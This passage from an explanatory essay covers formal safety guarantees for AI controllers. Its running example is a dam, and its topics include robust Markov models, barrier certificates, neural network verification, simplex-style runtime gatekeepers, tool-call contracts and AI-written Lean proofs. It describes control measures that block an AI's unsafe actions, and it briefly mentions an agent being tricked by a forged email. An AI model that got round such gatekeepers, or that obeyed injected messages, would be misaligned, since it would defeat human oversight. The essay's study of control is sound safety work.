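*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to cover several requirements at once. For the dam, these could be a limit on floods and a minimum supply of water.

### When the uncertainties are linked

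A controller that is still choosing its actions adds one more layer to the recursion. In each state s it picks the action with the best worst case:

V_{k+1}(s) = min over actions a of max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V_k(s′)

Here P(s, a) is the set of distributions over the next state s′. If the set contains every distribution with each probability in a given interval, the model is an interval Markov decision process. With more general sets, it is a robust Markov decision process. For intervals, the inner maximum is easy to find by giving every next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigning the rest to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits.

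The recursion picks the worst distribution separately for each state and action. This is right only if the distribution for one state and action doesn't constrain the distribution for any other, an assumption known as rectangularity. Suppose instead that both probabilities for the reservoir depend on how wet the season is. In the driest season, the reservoir becomes strained with probability 0.01 and then floods with probability 0.01, because the repair crew is away. In the wettest season, the probability of becoming strained rises to 0.03, but the probability of then flooding falls to 0.001 because the crew stays at the gates. Both probabilities change linearly between these extremes.

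With fixed probabilities a and b, the chance of a flood over three steps is ab(2 − a). Its highest value in any season is about 0.000232, so the plan passes. The recursion gives 0.000591 because it combines the strain of the wettest season with the flood risk of the driest. Treating the uncertainties as independent is therefore sound but can reject safe plans. The recursion's bound is exact if conditions can swing from one extreme to the other within a day.

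Without a rectangularity assumption, even finding the worst case for one fixed plan is NP-hard in general. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studied the rectangular case with discounted rewards and sets described by linear inequalities. If every state and action has its own independent set, a fixed policy can be evaluated in polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is in NP, so a good policy is easy to check once found. If the sets can link different actions in the same state, the best known bound is much weaker (PSPACE), and the best policy may have to choose actions at random. Pérez also showed that a polynomial-time algorithm for this decision problem would solve parity games in polynomial time, which is a long-standing open problem.

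Some sets let probabilities vary with partial independence. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) studies which sets allow a recursion at all. One candidate builds every probability from a few underlying factors that vary independently, which could suit a dam where the same storms and debris affect several gates. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) also cover "lightning does not strike twice" sets, in which only a limited number of states can depart from their usual probabilities. If only one of the reservoir's two probabilities could leave its midpoint, the worst case would be 0.000396 and the original plan would pass, but that assumption would need to be justified.

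### Certificates for infinitely many states

The level of a real reservoir can be any number in a range, and no table has room for them all. A function V that assigns a number to every state can take the table's place. It has to meet three conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.
- V(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state s.
- upper E[ V(next state) ] ≤ V(s) for every safe state s.

The upper probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the starting state s₀ is then at most V(s₀).

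To see why, follow the system under any model in the set and stop the clock at the first unsafe state. By the third condition, the expected value of V can never rise, so after n steps it is still at most V(s₀). But V is at least 1 in every history that has become unsafe and is never negative in the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of harm so far:

P(harm within n steps) ≤ E[ V after n steps ] ≤ V(s₀)

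The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the bound holds for unlimited time. It also holds if the true probabilities change at every step, because the argument uses only one-step probabilities.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. V is a supermartingale certificate, which control engineers often call a barrier certificate. The reservoir's table is a special case in which the state includes the number of steps left.

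For example, suppose a storm has left the reservoir high. Each hour the level rises 10 centimetres with a probability of at most 0.4, and otherwise it falls 10 centimetres. How likely is the dam to overflow before the level is back to normal? Let d be the distance to the top of the dam in centimetres, and try V = (2/3)^(d/10). It is never negative, and it is at least 1 once the water reaches the top. When the chance of a rise is 0.4, the expected next value is

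0.4 × (3/2)V + 0.6 × (2/3)V = 0.6V + 0.4V = V,

and with a smaller chance it is lower. So V is a certificate for every starting level and every probability up to 0.4. If the water starts 2.3 metres below the top, the upper probability of an overflow is (2/3)²³, or about 0.9 in 10,000. The proof takes one line of algebra, although it covers infinitely many levels and infinitely many models.

This example covers only the time until the water level returns to normal. If it also covered every later storm, there might be no useful bound. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves, under a mild assumption about the disturbances, that a system has some chance of staying safe forever only if it has a region that no possible disturbance can push it out of. If a run of storms can overflow a reservoir from any level, the reservoir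 has no such region, so it is certain to flood eventually.

A certificate for such a dam needs a time limit. The usual method lets the expected value of V rise by up to c in each step, which gives a bound of V(s₀) + cn over n steps. Suppose the operators keep the normal level 3.5 metres below the top, and the water never drops below that level. With the same function V, c is about 0.00000014 per hour. The bound is just under 1 in 10,000 for 30 days but about 12 in 10,000 for a year.

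The set can also contain every model close to a best estimate. According to *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025), the guarantee for unlimited time is in doubt if disturbances can be larger than the model assumes, and the probability bound is in doubt if only their distribution is wrong. To handle a wrong distribution, the paper requires the third condition to hold for every distribution whose mean and spread are close enough to the estimate. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) likewise defines barrier certificates that hold for a set of distributions.

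### Searching for the function

The certificate for the falling reservoir came from a lucky guess, but most systems need a search. One approach fixes the form of V, such as a polynomial of a given degree, and uses a solver to search for coefficients that meet the conditions everywhere. Another trains a neural network to be V. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced networks that certify reaching a goal before coming to harm, and tested them on three control tasks.

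Training can only make the conditions likely to hold, so someone still has to verify the finished network. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) lists the main methods. A logic solver can look for a state that breaks a condition, or a program can split the space into smaller and smaller pieces and bound the function on each. A third method checks the conditions at a grid of points, with a safety margin. If V can change by at most 10 per metre, and every state is within a centimetre of a grid point, a margin of 0.1 covers the change in V between any state and its nearest grid point. The network for V can be small, so verifying it is easier than verifying a large network that controls the gates, which is a separate problem.

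Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, build verification into the training. They divide the space into cells, calculate a guaranteed bound on each condition in each cell, and train until the bounds show that every condition holds in every cell. V is then a valid certificate by construction. Their systems run in continuous time with random noise, and each certificate below guarantees at least a 95% chance of reaching the goal safely. "Random growth" means quantities that drift and fluctuate in proportion to their size.

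| System | Dimensions | Time | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random growth | 2 | 14 seconds | 607 |
| Random growth | 3 | 11 minutes | 7,319 |
| Random growth | 4 | 71 minutes | 61,228 |
| Random growth | 5 | 32 hours | 342,208 |
| Tilt-rotor aircraft, controller trained at the same time | 3 | 23 hours | 167,411 |

The best earlier method ran out of memory at three dimensions, so this is progress. The aircraft result is the most encouraging, because the model is based on NASA's XV-15 and the controller is a neural network trained together with its certificate. But a 95% guarantee allows a failure rate of up to 5%, which is 500 times the town's limit of 1 in 10,000. The aircraft reached its goal safely in every simulated flight, so its true failure rate may be far lower, but the certificate doesn't prove that. These certificates also depend on knowing the noise distribution exactly. A proof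 for a set of distributions would have to meet the third condition for every distribution in the set.

### Certificates for temporal logic

Some requirements can't be reduced to avoiding a set of states. For example, a plan can violate "whenever the reservoir is strained, it eventually returns to normal" without failing at any single moment. Such requirements are ω-regular properties, a class that includes everything linear temporal logic can express about infinite runs.

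*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025), which ARIA helped to fund, divides the proof into two parts. One certificate shows that the system leaves a chosen region with probability at most q. Another shows that if the system stays in the region, it meets the formula with certainty. Together they prove that the formula holds with probability at least 1 − q. The paper also proves that a suitable region always exists, however close the bound must be to the true probability.

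The method was tested on small systems, such as a gambler who wins $1 on each bet with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses $1. If the gambler starts with $50, the probability of reaching $100 before falling below $10 is about 0.828. Polynomials of degree 2 gave a range from 0.61 to 1 in about 5 seconds, and polynomials of degree 5 narrowed it to between 0.807 and 0.880 in about a minute. Both ranges contain the true value, but they are still far too wide for a limit of 1 in 10,000, even though the system has only one variable.

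In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, Henzinger, Mallik, Žikelić and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method. They pair the system with an automaton, a simple machine that tracks how much of the formula the system has fulfilled so far. Their solver can search for a controller and its certificate together, and they too tested it on random walks.

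Other researchers have studied whether a suitable certificate always exists. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, rank several kinds by what each can prove. The most powerful kind can certify every Markov chain that meets its formula with certainty, though their search algorithm is for the second most powerful. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) shows that certificates with a single number per state can also certify these chains if the states can be listed one by one. When the formula holds with some other probability, they can prove a bound as close to it as desired. So a proof may exist even when a search fails, but these theorems don't make it easier to find.

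Reinforcement learning may help with the search for a certificate. It estimates a value function, which gives the reward an agent can expect from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) that subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate, given a suitable reward and some conditions on how quickly the system makes progress. The theorem covers continuous systems, but their experiments used a small grid world where they could solve for the value function exactly. A learned value function would contain errors and still need checking. The result also applies only to formulas that hold with certainty.

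### Ambiguity tubes

Backward recursion starts from the harm, but one can also work forwards from the present. An ambiguity tube is a sequence of sets, one for each moment, where each set contains every probability distribution the state could have at that moment. Wu, Villanueva and Houska developed the idea in *Ambiguity Tube MPC* (2022) for controllers that replan at every step. Dalrymple suggested such tubes in the 2024 call as a possible way to state and check claims about probabilities at different times.

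With the original intervals, the probability that the reservoir is strained after one step is between 0.01 and 0.03. After two steps, the probability of a flood is at most 0.0003 and the probability of being strained is at most 0.0297. Storing only these ranges saves memory but loses information about how the probabilities depend on each other. The two maxima can't occur together, because the first requires a high chance of becoming strained in the first step and the second requires a low one. Combining them gives a bound of 0.000597 on the probability of a flood after the third step, slightly above the true worst case of 0.000591.

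The loss is harmless here, but it can build up over many steps. In return, a tube shows how the risk develops over the day, so the operators can compare it with their sensor readings. *A Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Static and Dynamic Uncertainties* (2024) uses box-shaped tubes to plan battery charging in a smart grid.

### Too many states

A model that divides each of three quantities into 100 bands has a million states. An interval model stores a lower and an upper bound for every pair of states under every action, so it may need up to a trillion pairs of bounds per action. For comparison, the largest benchmarks for *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a tool that can use graphics processors to speed up the recursion, have tens of millions of transitions.

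*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) presents a way to save memory when random disturbances affect each quantity independently. The model stores bounds for each quantity separately and multiplies them when needed. With three quantities, each divided into 100 bands, each state and action needs 300 pairs of bounds instead of a million. On systems with six and seven dimensions, Mathiesen and colleagues proved success probabilities above 0.95 where existing tools returned only trivial bounds. With more quantities, the method helps less than these figures suggest, because the number of states still grows exponentially. A storm that affects several gauges at once would need a more complicated model, such as a mixture of independent ones.

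A certificate doesn't need to list the states, but verifying it often requires dividing the state space into a grid of cells. Kong and colleagues split only the cells where a condition fails and merge neighbouring cells where it holds easily. Even so, their method took 27 times longer in five dimensions than in four. If a sixth dimension slowed it by the same factor, a run would take about five weeks.

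They also tried checking a million random states instead of the whole space. This took about 94 seconds for a system with ten dimensions and gave a success probability above 99.999%. But the bound holds only if the conditions hold everywhere, and they may fail in up to about 0.013% of the space, as measured by the sampling. As with ordinary tests, the sample may miss the rare states that lead to a flood. A gatekeeper shouldn't accept such a result as a proof, but engineers could use it to decide which controllers are worth a slower proof.

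Another remedy is to divide a complicated task into simpler stages. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) does this, learning a controller and a certificate for each stage. Each stage is easier to verify, but the bounds on failure probability add up. If each of ten stages fails with probability at most 0.001, the whole task can fail with probability up to about 0.01.

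### Bounds too wide to be useful

A sound bound can still be vacuous, for example if it shows only that the probability of a flood is at most 1. Wide intervals loosen a bound most over long periods. If the reservoir's original intervals apply for a year of eight-hour steps, the probability of a flood is about 1% at their lower ends and 27% at their upper ends. The upper figure is higher than any limit a town would accept.

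Some of the width comes from the method. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example in which a system moves from one region to one of six, depending on a disturbance with five equally likely ranges. The range with the largest disturbances always pushes the system into region 5 or 6, so it lands in one of the two at least 20% of the time. But which one is unknown, so each region on its own has a lower probability of 0. An interval model therefore allows a distribution in which the system never reaches either. If these are the two safe regions, the model gives a lower bound of 0 on the probability of safety, even though the true probability is at least 20%.

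Gracia and Lahijanian let the model move to a *group* of regions with a fixed probability, and an opponent then picks the region within the group. They prove that, for the same division into regions and the same disturbances, this is at least as tight as setting probability intervals for single regions or for groups. It also takes less computation than intervals for groups, because finding the worst case no longer requires solving a linear program in each state.

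Tighter bounds often take more time or memory to compute. Mathiesen and colleagues and Gracia and Lahijanian report that barrier certificates tend to give looser bounds than finite models but can avoid storing millions of states. Polynomials of higher degree tightened the gambler's bounds but took longer to find. Training the controller together with its certificate can also help, because the controller learns to stay where the proof is easy, although it may waste water as a result.

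A better method can remove only the width that the earlier method added. For the reservoir with its original, independent intervals, the exact worst case is 0.000591, and a model that the hydrologists had not ruled out reaches it. A better algorithm could not have let that plan pass, so the town would need better evidence about the river or a safer plan.

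## Guarantees for neural networks and the actions they propose

The certificates in the last section covered fixed plans and controllers small enough to analyse. The dam's AI would more likely be a large neural network that proposes new gate settings every hour. One could prove two things about it.

A proof about the network covers every input in some range. It might show that the network never opens a gate beyond 60% while the reservoir is within a metre of its normal level. Engineers do the proof before the network goes into use and repeat it whenever they retrain the network.

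A proof about an action covers only what the network proposes now, from the current state. It doesn't need to account for how the network works internally. But the gatekeeper has to finish a new proof within each hour, and the dam needs a fallback action for when the proof fails.

### Bounding a network of two neurons

Suppose a tiny network controls the intake of the dam's turbine. It opens the intake as the water rises above its normal level, then closes it again at high water, when debris could damage the turbine. If x is the level in metres above normal, the network calculates

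a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = a − 2b

and opens the intake by the fraction y. Here a and b are neurons of a very common type (ReLU), which output zero unless their input is positive. The property to prove is that y is at most 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1.

Bound propagation passes the whole range of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. The simplest version keeps an interval for each neuron. Since a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, y can be at most 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property, because it combines a = 1, which happens only at x = 1, with b = 0, which happens only when x is at most 0.5. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

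Linear bounds do better because they keep track of how each neuron depends on x. Over this range, a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≥ (x − 0.5)/4, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

The bound on b uses a slope of 1/4, but any slope from 0 to 1 is valid. Verification tools adjust such slopes to get the tightest result, which in this case is 0.75, still above 0.6.

Branch and bound splits the problem at a point where a neuron switches on, then bounds each part separately:

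- If x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0, so y = 0.
- If x ≥ 0, a is exactly x. With a slope of 1/2 for b, y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Both results are below 0.6, which completes the proof. The split and the slopes also form a certificate, because a checker only has to redo the arithmetic. Dalrymple's 2024 call lists branch-and-bound trees among the certificates that ARIA's language could support.

Each further split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, but with good bounds, most neurons usually don't need to be split.

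### What current tools can verify

An annual competition measures how far these methods reach. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. For each problem, a tool has to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between types of network:

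| Network | Parameters | Question | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Do the conditions hold in every state? | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Is the advice acceptable across ranges of five inputs? | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Can tiny changes to an image alter its label? | 123 of 200 |
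| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The same | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The same | 18 of 18 |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is larger than the 100-million-parameter network mentioned in ARIA's call, but Dalrymple was asking for a language that could store such a network and reason about its internal structure. Each of the 18 proofs about VGG16 concerns changes to the pixels of one photograph, in some cases a single pixel, so it does not apply to any other photograph. The collision-avoidance networks are about 10,000 times smaller, but the proofs about them cover whole ranges of flight conditions, which is closer to what is needed for a dam. Those proofs originally took from seconds to days, and in 2026 several tools finished all of them within a limit of about two minutes per proof.

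The transformers matter most for frontier AI, because language models are transformers too. The benchmark's designers made these transformers unusually shallow and narrow. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 2 million times as many. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems. But the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark is badly suited to exposing false proofs because its designers removed most cases with counterexamples.

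*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the behaviour of attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a real language model with 124 million parameters. Attention is the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on other words in the text. In the second layer, the paper's method certified 48% of the tested cases on one measure for very small disturbances, compared with 0.2% for a standard linear-bound method. This is useful for checking explanations of how the model works, but it is far from a guarantee about what GPT-2 writes.

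Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that an image classifier trained this way to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value classified 84% of test images correctly, and the winning tool could certify 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

The tools can also be wrong. In the main track, eight received penalties for incorrect or unsupported answers, ranging from one for the winner to 955 for a tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received none, although its developers had Claude write it over two months. Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, which the deployed network doesn't use. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring tools to produce checkable proofs as a longer-term goal, but a gatekeeper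 would need such proofs from the start.

### Keeping a safe way out

It is often easier to check the next action. The black-box simplex architecture that Ammann describes does this by making sure that a safe way out always exists. Engineers using the older simplex design had to prove in advance that the backup controller was safe, which is hard when the system is nonlinear. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement, so that both the AI and the backup can be untrusted neural networks. People have to trust only the model of the system and a decision module, which stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At each step:

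1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands that should bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks whether this sequence, with its last command repeated forever, keeps the system safe under every disturbance the model allows. If so, it replaces the stored sequence.
4. The system carries out the first command in the stored sequence and keeps the rest.

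In the earlier storm example, the dam overflows at 44.5 metres and the water rises by up to 0.9 metres an hour. Suppose the gates take an hour to open, but once fully open they lower the level however hard it rains, and the river can carry everything they release. With the water at 42.5 metres, the AI proposes keeping the gates shut for another hour. In the worst case, the water rises 0.9 metres during that hour and another 0.9 while the gates open. The command passes because the resulting peak of 44.3 metres is below the overflow level.

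An hour later the water is at 43.1 metres, and the AI again proposes waiting. If the gates stay closed, the水 water could now peak at 44.9 metres, so the decision module rejects the proposal. It follows the rest of the stored sequence instead, which is to open the gates now, and the water then peaks at 44.0 metres at most.

The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a stored sequence that is safe. After the first command, the rest of that sequence is still safe, because the check covered every disturbance. The decision module replaces it only with another safe sequence, so the system always has a safe sequence to follow, whatever the AI and the backup controller produce. If a check takes too long, the system continues with the stored sequence. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks alone caused a collision, but with the architecture added, the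 aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

A decision module could also keep the system safe by rejecting every proposal, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second theorem that gives conditions under which the AI stays in control. Each of the AI's commands must leave some safe sequence available, the backup controller must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe sequence. A poor backup controller therefore makes the AI less useful but does not make the system less safe.

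The induction covers every disturbance in the model, so it doesn't carry over directly to a limit on probability. If each hourly check allowed a new 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood, the chance over a year could reach 58%. The decision module could instead accept a new sequence only if its upper probability of a flood is no higher than that of the stored sequence, recalculated from the current state. The upper probability would then never rise on average, like a supermartingale, and the total risk would stay within the original limit. However, this rule would take control away from the AI more often.

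### When there is no safe fallback

Dalrymple's call describes training backup controllers as the most promising way to get AI systems that people can certify. The backup must be able to ensure safety from every state the main AI could reach within a short time. This usually means bringing the system to a condition where it can stay indefinitely. For example, a car can pull over and stop, and a drone can land. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a swarm of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that don't intersect, but they will eventually run out of fuel, so circling only gives people time to intervene.

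The induction also needs a safe sequence to start from. If the operators first switch on the system when the water is at 43.9 metres, the water could reach 44.8 metres even if the gates are opened immediately. No sequence then passes the check, and the architecture doesn't specify what to do. The same thing happens if a storm is worse than the model allows.

Other systems have no safe condition to return to. A surgical robot, for example, can't safely stop halfway through an operation. Some actions also can't be undone, such as publishing instructions for making a pathogen. A backup controller can't help after such an action, so the check would have to show that the action is harmless, which would require modelling all its effects.

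### Text, tool calls and people

Free text raises this problem in nearly every sentence. The simplex check needs a set of states, a set of commands, and a rule for what can happen next. Engineers can agree on these for a gate. But after a chatbot replies, the next state includes what the reader believes and decides to do, and there is no agreed way to describe that.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition shows how much researchers have to leave out to make text verifiable. It contains two small classifiers of about 4,000 parameters each, trained on medical questions and on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box around a sentence's known paraphrases. The winning tool proved this for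 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs don't cover new paraphrases that fall outside the box, or the language model that produced the numbers.

Agents are easier to check when they act by calling tools, because each call has a name and definite arguments. *Soteria* (2026) gives every tool a contract like those for programs. Rules in first-order logic then apply to the whole record of calls. An execution conforms if every call meets its precondition and the record satisfies every rule. For an agent at the dam, the rules might include:

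- In set_gate(g, p), p must be between 0 and 100.
- If p is above 50, a successful call to sound_siren must come earlier in the record.

A gatekeeper can block set_gate(2, 80) if the siren hasn't sounded, even if someone has tricked the agent with a forged email. This guarantee is valuable and takes little compute to check, but it covers only the record of calls, not what happens on the river. People may have ignored the siren, and a definition of conformity without probabilities can't express a 1 in 10,000 limit on floods.

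Blocking single calls also can't enforce some rules. Suppose the agent must close every gate within two hours of opening it. Opening a gate doesn't break the rule, and if the agent then leaves it open for too long, there is no call to block. Before allowing the agent to open a gate, the gatekeeper would have to make sure that something else could close it, which again requires a backup.

Checking the agent's whole plan before it starts would avoid this, but later calls usually depend on the results of earlier ones. If each of ten calls can return three kinds of result, there are 59,049 possible records. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists scalability among the main open problems, along with the gap between what people mean and what the rules state and a "verifier tax" on enforcement. It also discusses whether the response to a violation makes the task safe again.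 For example, stopping the agent after it has opened one gate but before it has closed another could be worse than letting it finish.

Messages to people remain the hardest case. A precondition on `send_message` can restrict who receives a message, but it can't bound what the text will persuade them to do. The engineers could limit the agent to a short list of approved messages and treat the upstream operator's response as a Knightian choice. That restriction would be reasonable at a dam, but it would remove most of the reason for using a language model as a general assistant.

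### Bounding harm with plausible theories

A gatekeeper can also block actions without a world model that everyone trusts, if it uses the bound on harm that Bengio and colleagues derive from a list of candidate theories in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

Suppose the true theory is on the list with prior probability π. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that its posterior never falls below δπ, however long the learning continues. This follows because, when the data come from the true theory, the inverse of its posterior never rises on average. The chance that this inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above δπ,

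P(harm under the true theory) ≤ max over theories i of [ P(i | data) × P(harm under i) ] / (δπ).

For example, suppose two theories of the river have priors of 90% and 10%, and the data move these to 99% and 1%. A plan has a 1 in a million chance of causing a flood under the first theory and a 1 in 20,000 chance under the second. With δ = 1% and π at least 10%, δπ is at least 0.001. The bound comes to about 1 in 1,000, so the plan fails the town's limit even though its risk is well within that limit under both theories.

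A related result is more useful here. If a threshold α is below δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory's posterior never falls below α. The gatekeeper can therefore treat the theories with a posterior of at least α like a credal set and use the most pessimistic one. In the example this gives 1 in 20,000, and the plan passes.

But the 1% chance that the guarantee fails is itself 100 times the town's limit. Setting δ to 1 in 20,000 lowers the sum of the two risks to 1 in 10,000 and still keeps both theories. In general, though, a smaller δ means keeping more theories.

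The larger difficulty is that nobody knows π. If the prior halves with every extra bit in a theory's description, a true theory of 100 bits has a prior of about 1 in 10³⁰. The threshold must then be so low that very strange theories remain, and some of them will predict a flood whatever the AI does. Data will eventually rule out most false theories, but not those that are wrong only about storms nobody has yet seen.

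### Training models to prove their answers

People who can state exactly what counts as a correct answer can train the AI to supply a proof with each one. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call the result a self-proving model. Their test case is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3, because

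84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so none can be greater than 6. The wrong answer 3 also divides both numbers, but no pair of whole numbers could prove it correct, because the left-hand side is always a multiple of 6 and so can't equal 3.

The verifier's soundness guarantees that, for every input, no model, however powerful, can get a wrong answer accepted with probability greater than s, which is zero in this example. The model's verifiability, β, is the share of typical inputs for which it gives an answer and a proof that the verifier accepts, so this guarantee holds only on average. The model is therefore correct at least β − s of the time.

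Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000. An ordinary version gave the right answer 99.8% of the time but did not prove it. After training on examples of accepted proofs, the model proved its answer for 60.3% of inputs. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof, raised this to 78.3%. The best result, 96%, came from training on examples that also showed intermediate steps of the calculation.

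They also proved a theorem about learning from accepted proofs. If a good enough set of parameters exists and each proof contains at most C tokens, then a number of examples proportional to C²/ε² is enough to produce, on average, a model that proves its answers for a share 1 − ε of inputs. Halving the failure rate or doubling the maximum proof length takes four times as many examples. But the theorem assumes that the model's chance of reproducing an accepted proof is a concave function of its parameters, which is generally false for deep networks. It also doesn't cover the reinforcement learning method, and each new type of question needs its own model.

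The approach would work for the dam, because the table of flood probabilities in the last section is already a proof of this kind. An AI could learn to send such a table with each plan, and the checker would reject any table that didn't show that the plan met the limit. If the AI proposed a new plan every hour and failed to give a valid proof for 4% of them, the backup would take over about once a day.

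## Programs and proofs written by AI

A gatekeeper is of little use if nobody can find the proofs it requires. Finding them used to take more effort than any other part of formal verification, and AI has changed this part the most.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what each program can do to the others. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its C code does only what its specification allows. The code was about 8,700 lines long. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including the tools the team had to build first, whereas designing and writing the kernel took about two. That is roughly half a working day of proof for every line of code. Even if the effort grew only in proportion to size, a program of a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years.

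DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested whether such proofs would stop real attackers. Its HACMS programme fitted drones and other vehicles with seL4 and other verified components, then had professional hackers try to break in. In one exercise, the hackers started with control of the camera software on a helicopter's onboard computer and failed to reach the flight-critical systems. In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann treats HACMS as evidence that verified components can withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. She adds that proof effort has scaled poorly as systems grow.

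### Proofs in days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a serious gap in an earlier version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year grant to translate the proof into Lean when AI completed the translation in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

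According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in August 2026, over five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library. They produced about six billion output tokens. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded once they shared a graph of theorem statements, which showed what each proof depended on and what to try next.

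The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, describes how the agents corrected each other. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another's plan relied on a false claim about denominators, and the second agent dropped the plan. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents expected the rest of one major step to take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening.

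The Fermat agents were translating a proof that people already had. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude for about six weeks and released a proof on 20 November 2026. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives its size as about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The Riemann case is more relevant to a gatekeeper, because nobody will already have a proof about a new plan for the dam.

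Checking the proof took far less time than the six weeks spent finding it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the proof through several independent checkers. One of them, nanoda, accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, did so in just over three minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes this version and a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of how hard a proof was. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, the original would have taken about 1,700 person-years and the compact version fewer than eight.

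Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the start-up Axiom Math has used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Smaller results can be formalised without a laboratory's budget. In an experiment described by Anthropic, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

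Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand every argument in his own proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page explanation that is still incomplete. People can rely on the result anyway because they understand the statement and have good reason to trust the checkers, and a gatekeeper would work the same way.

### From theorems to software

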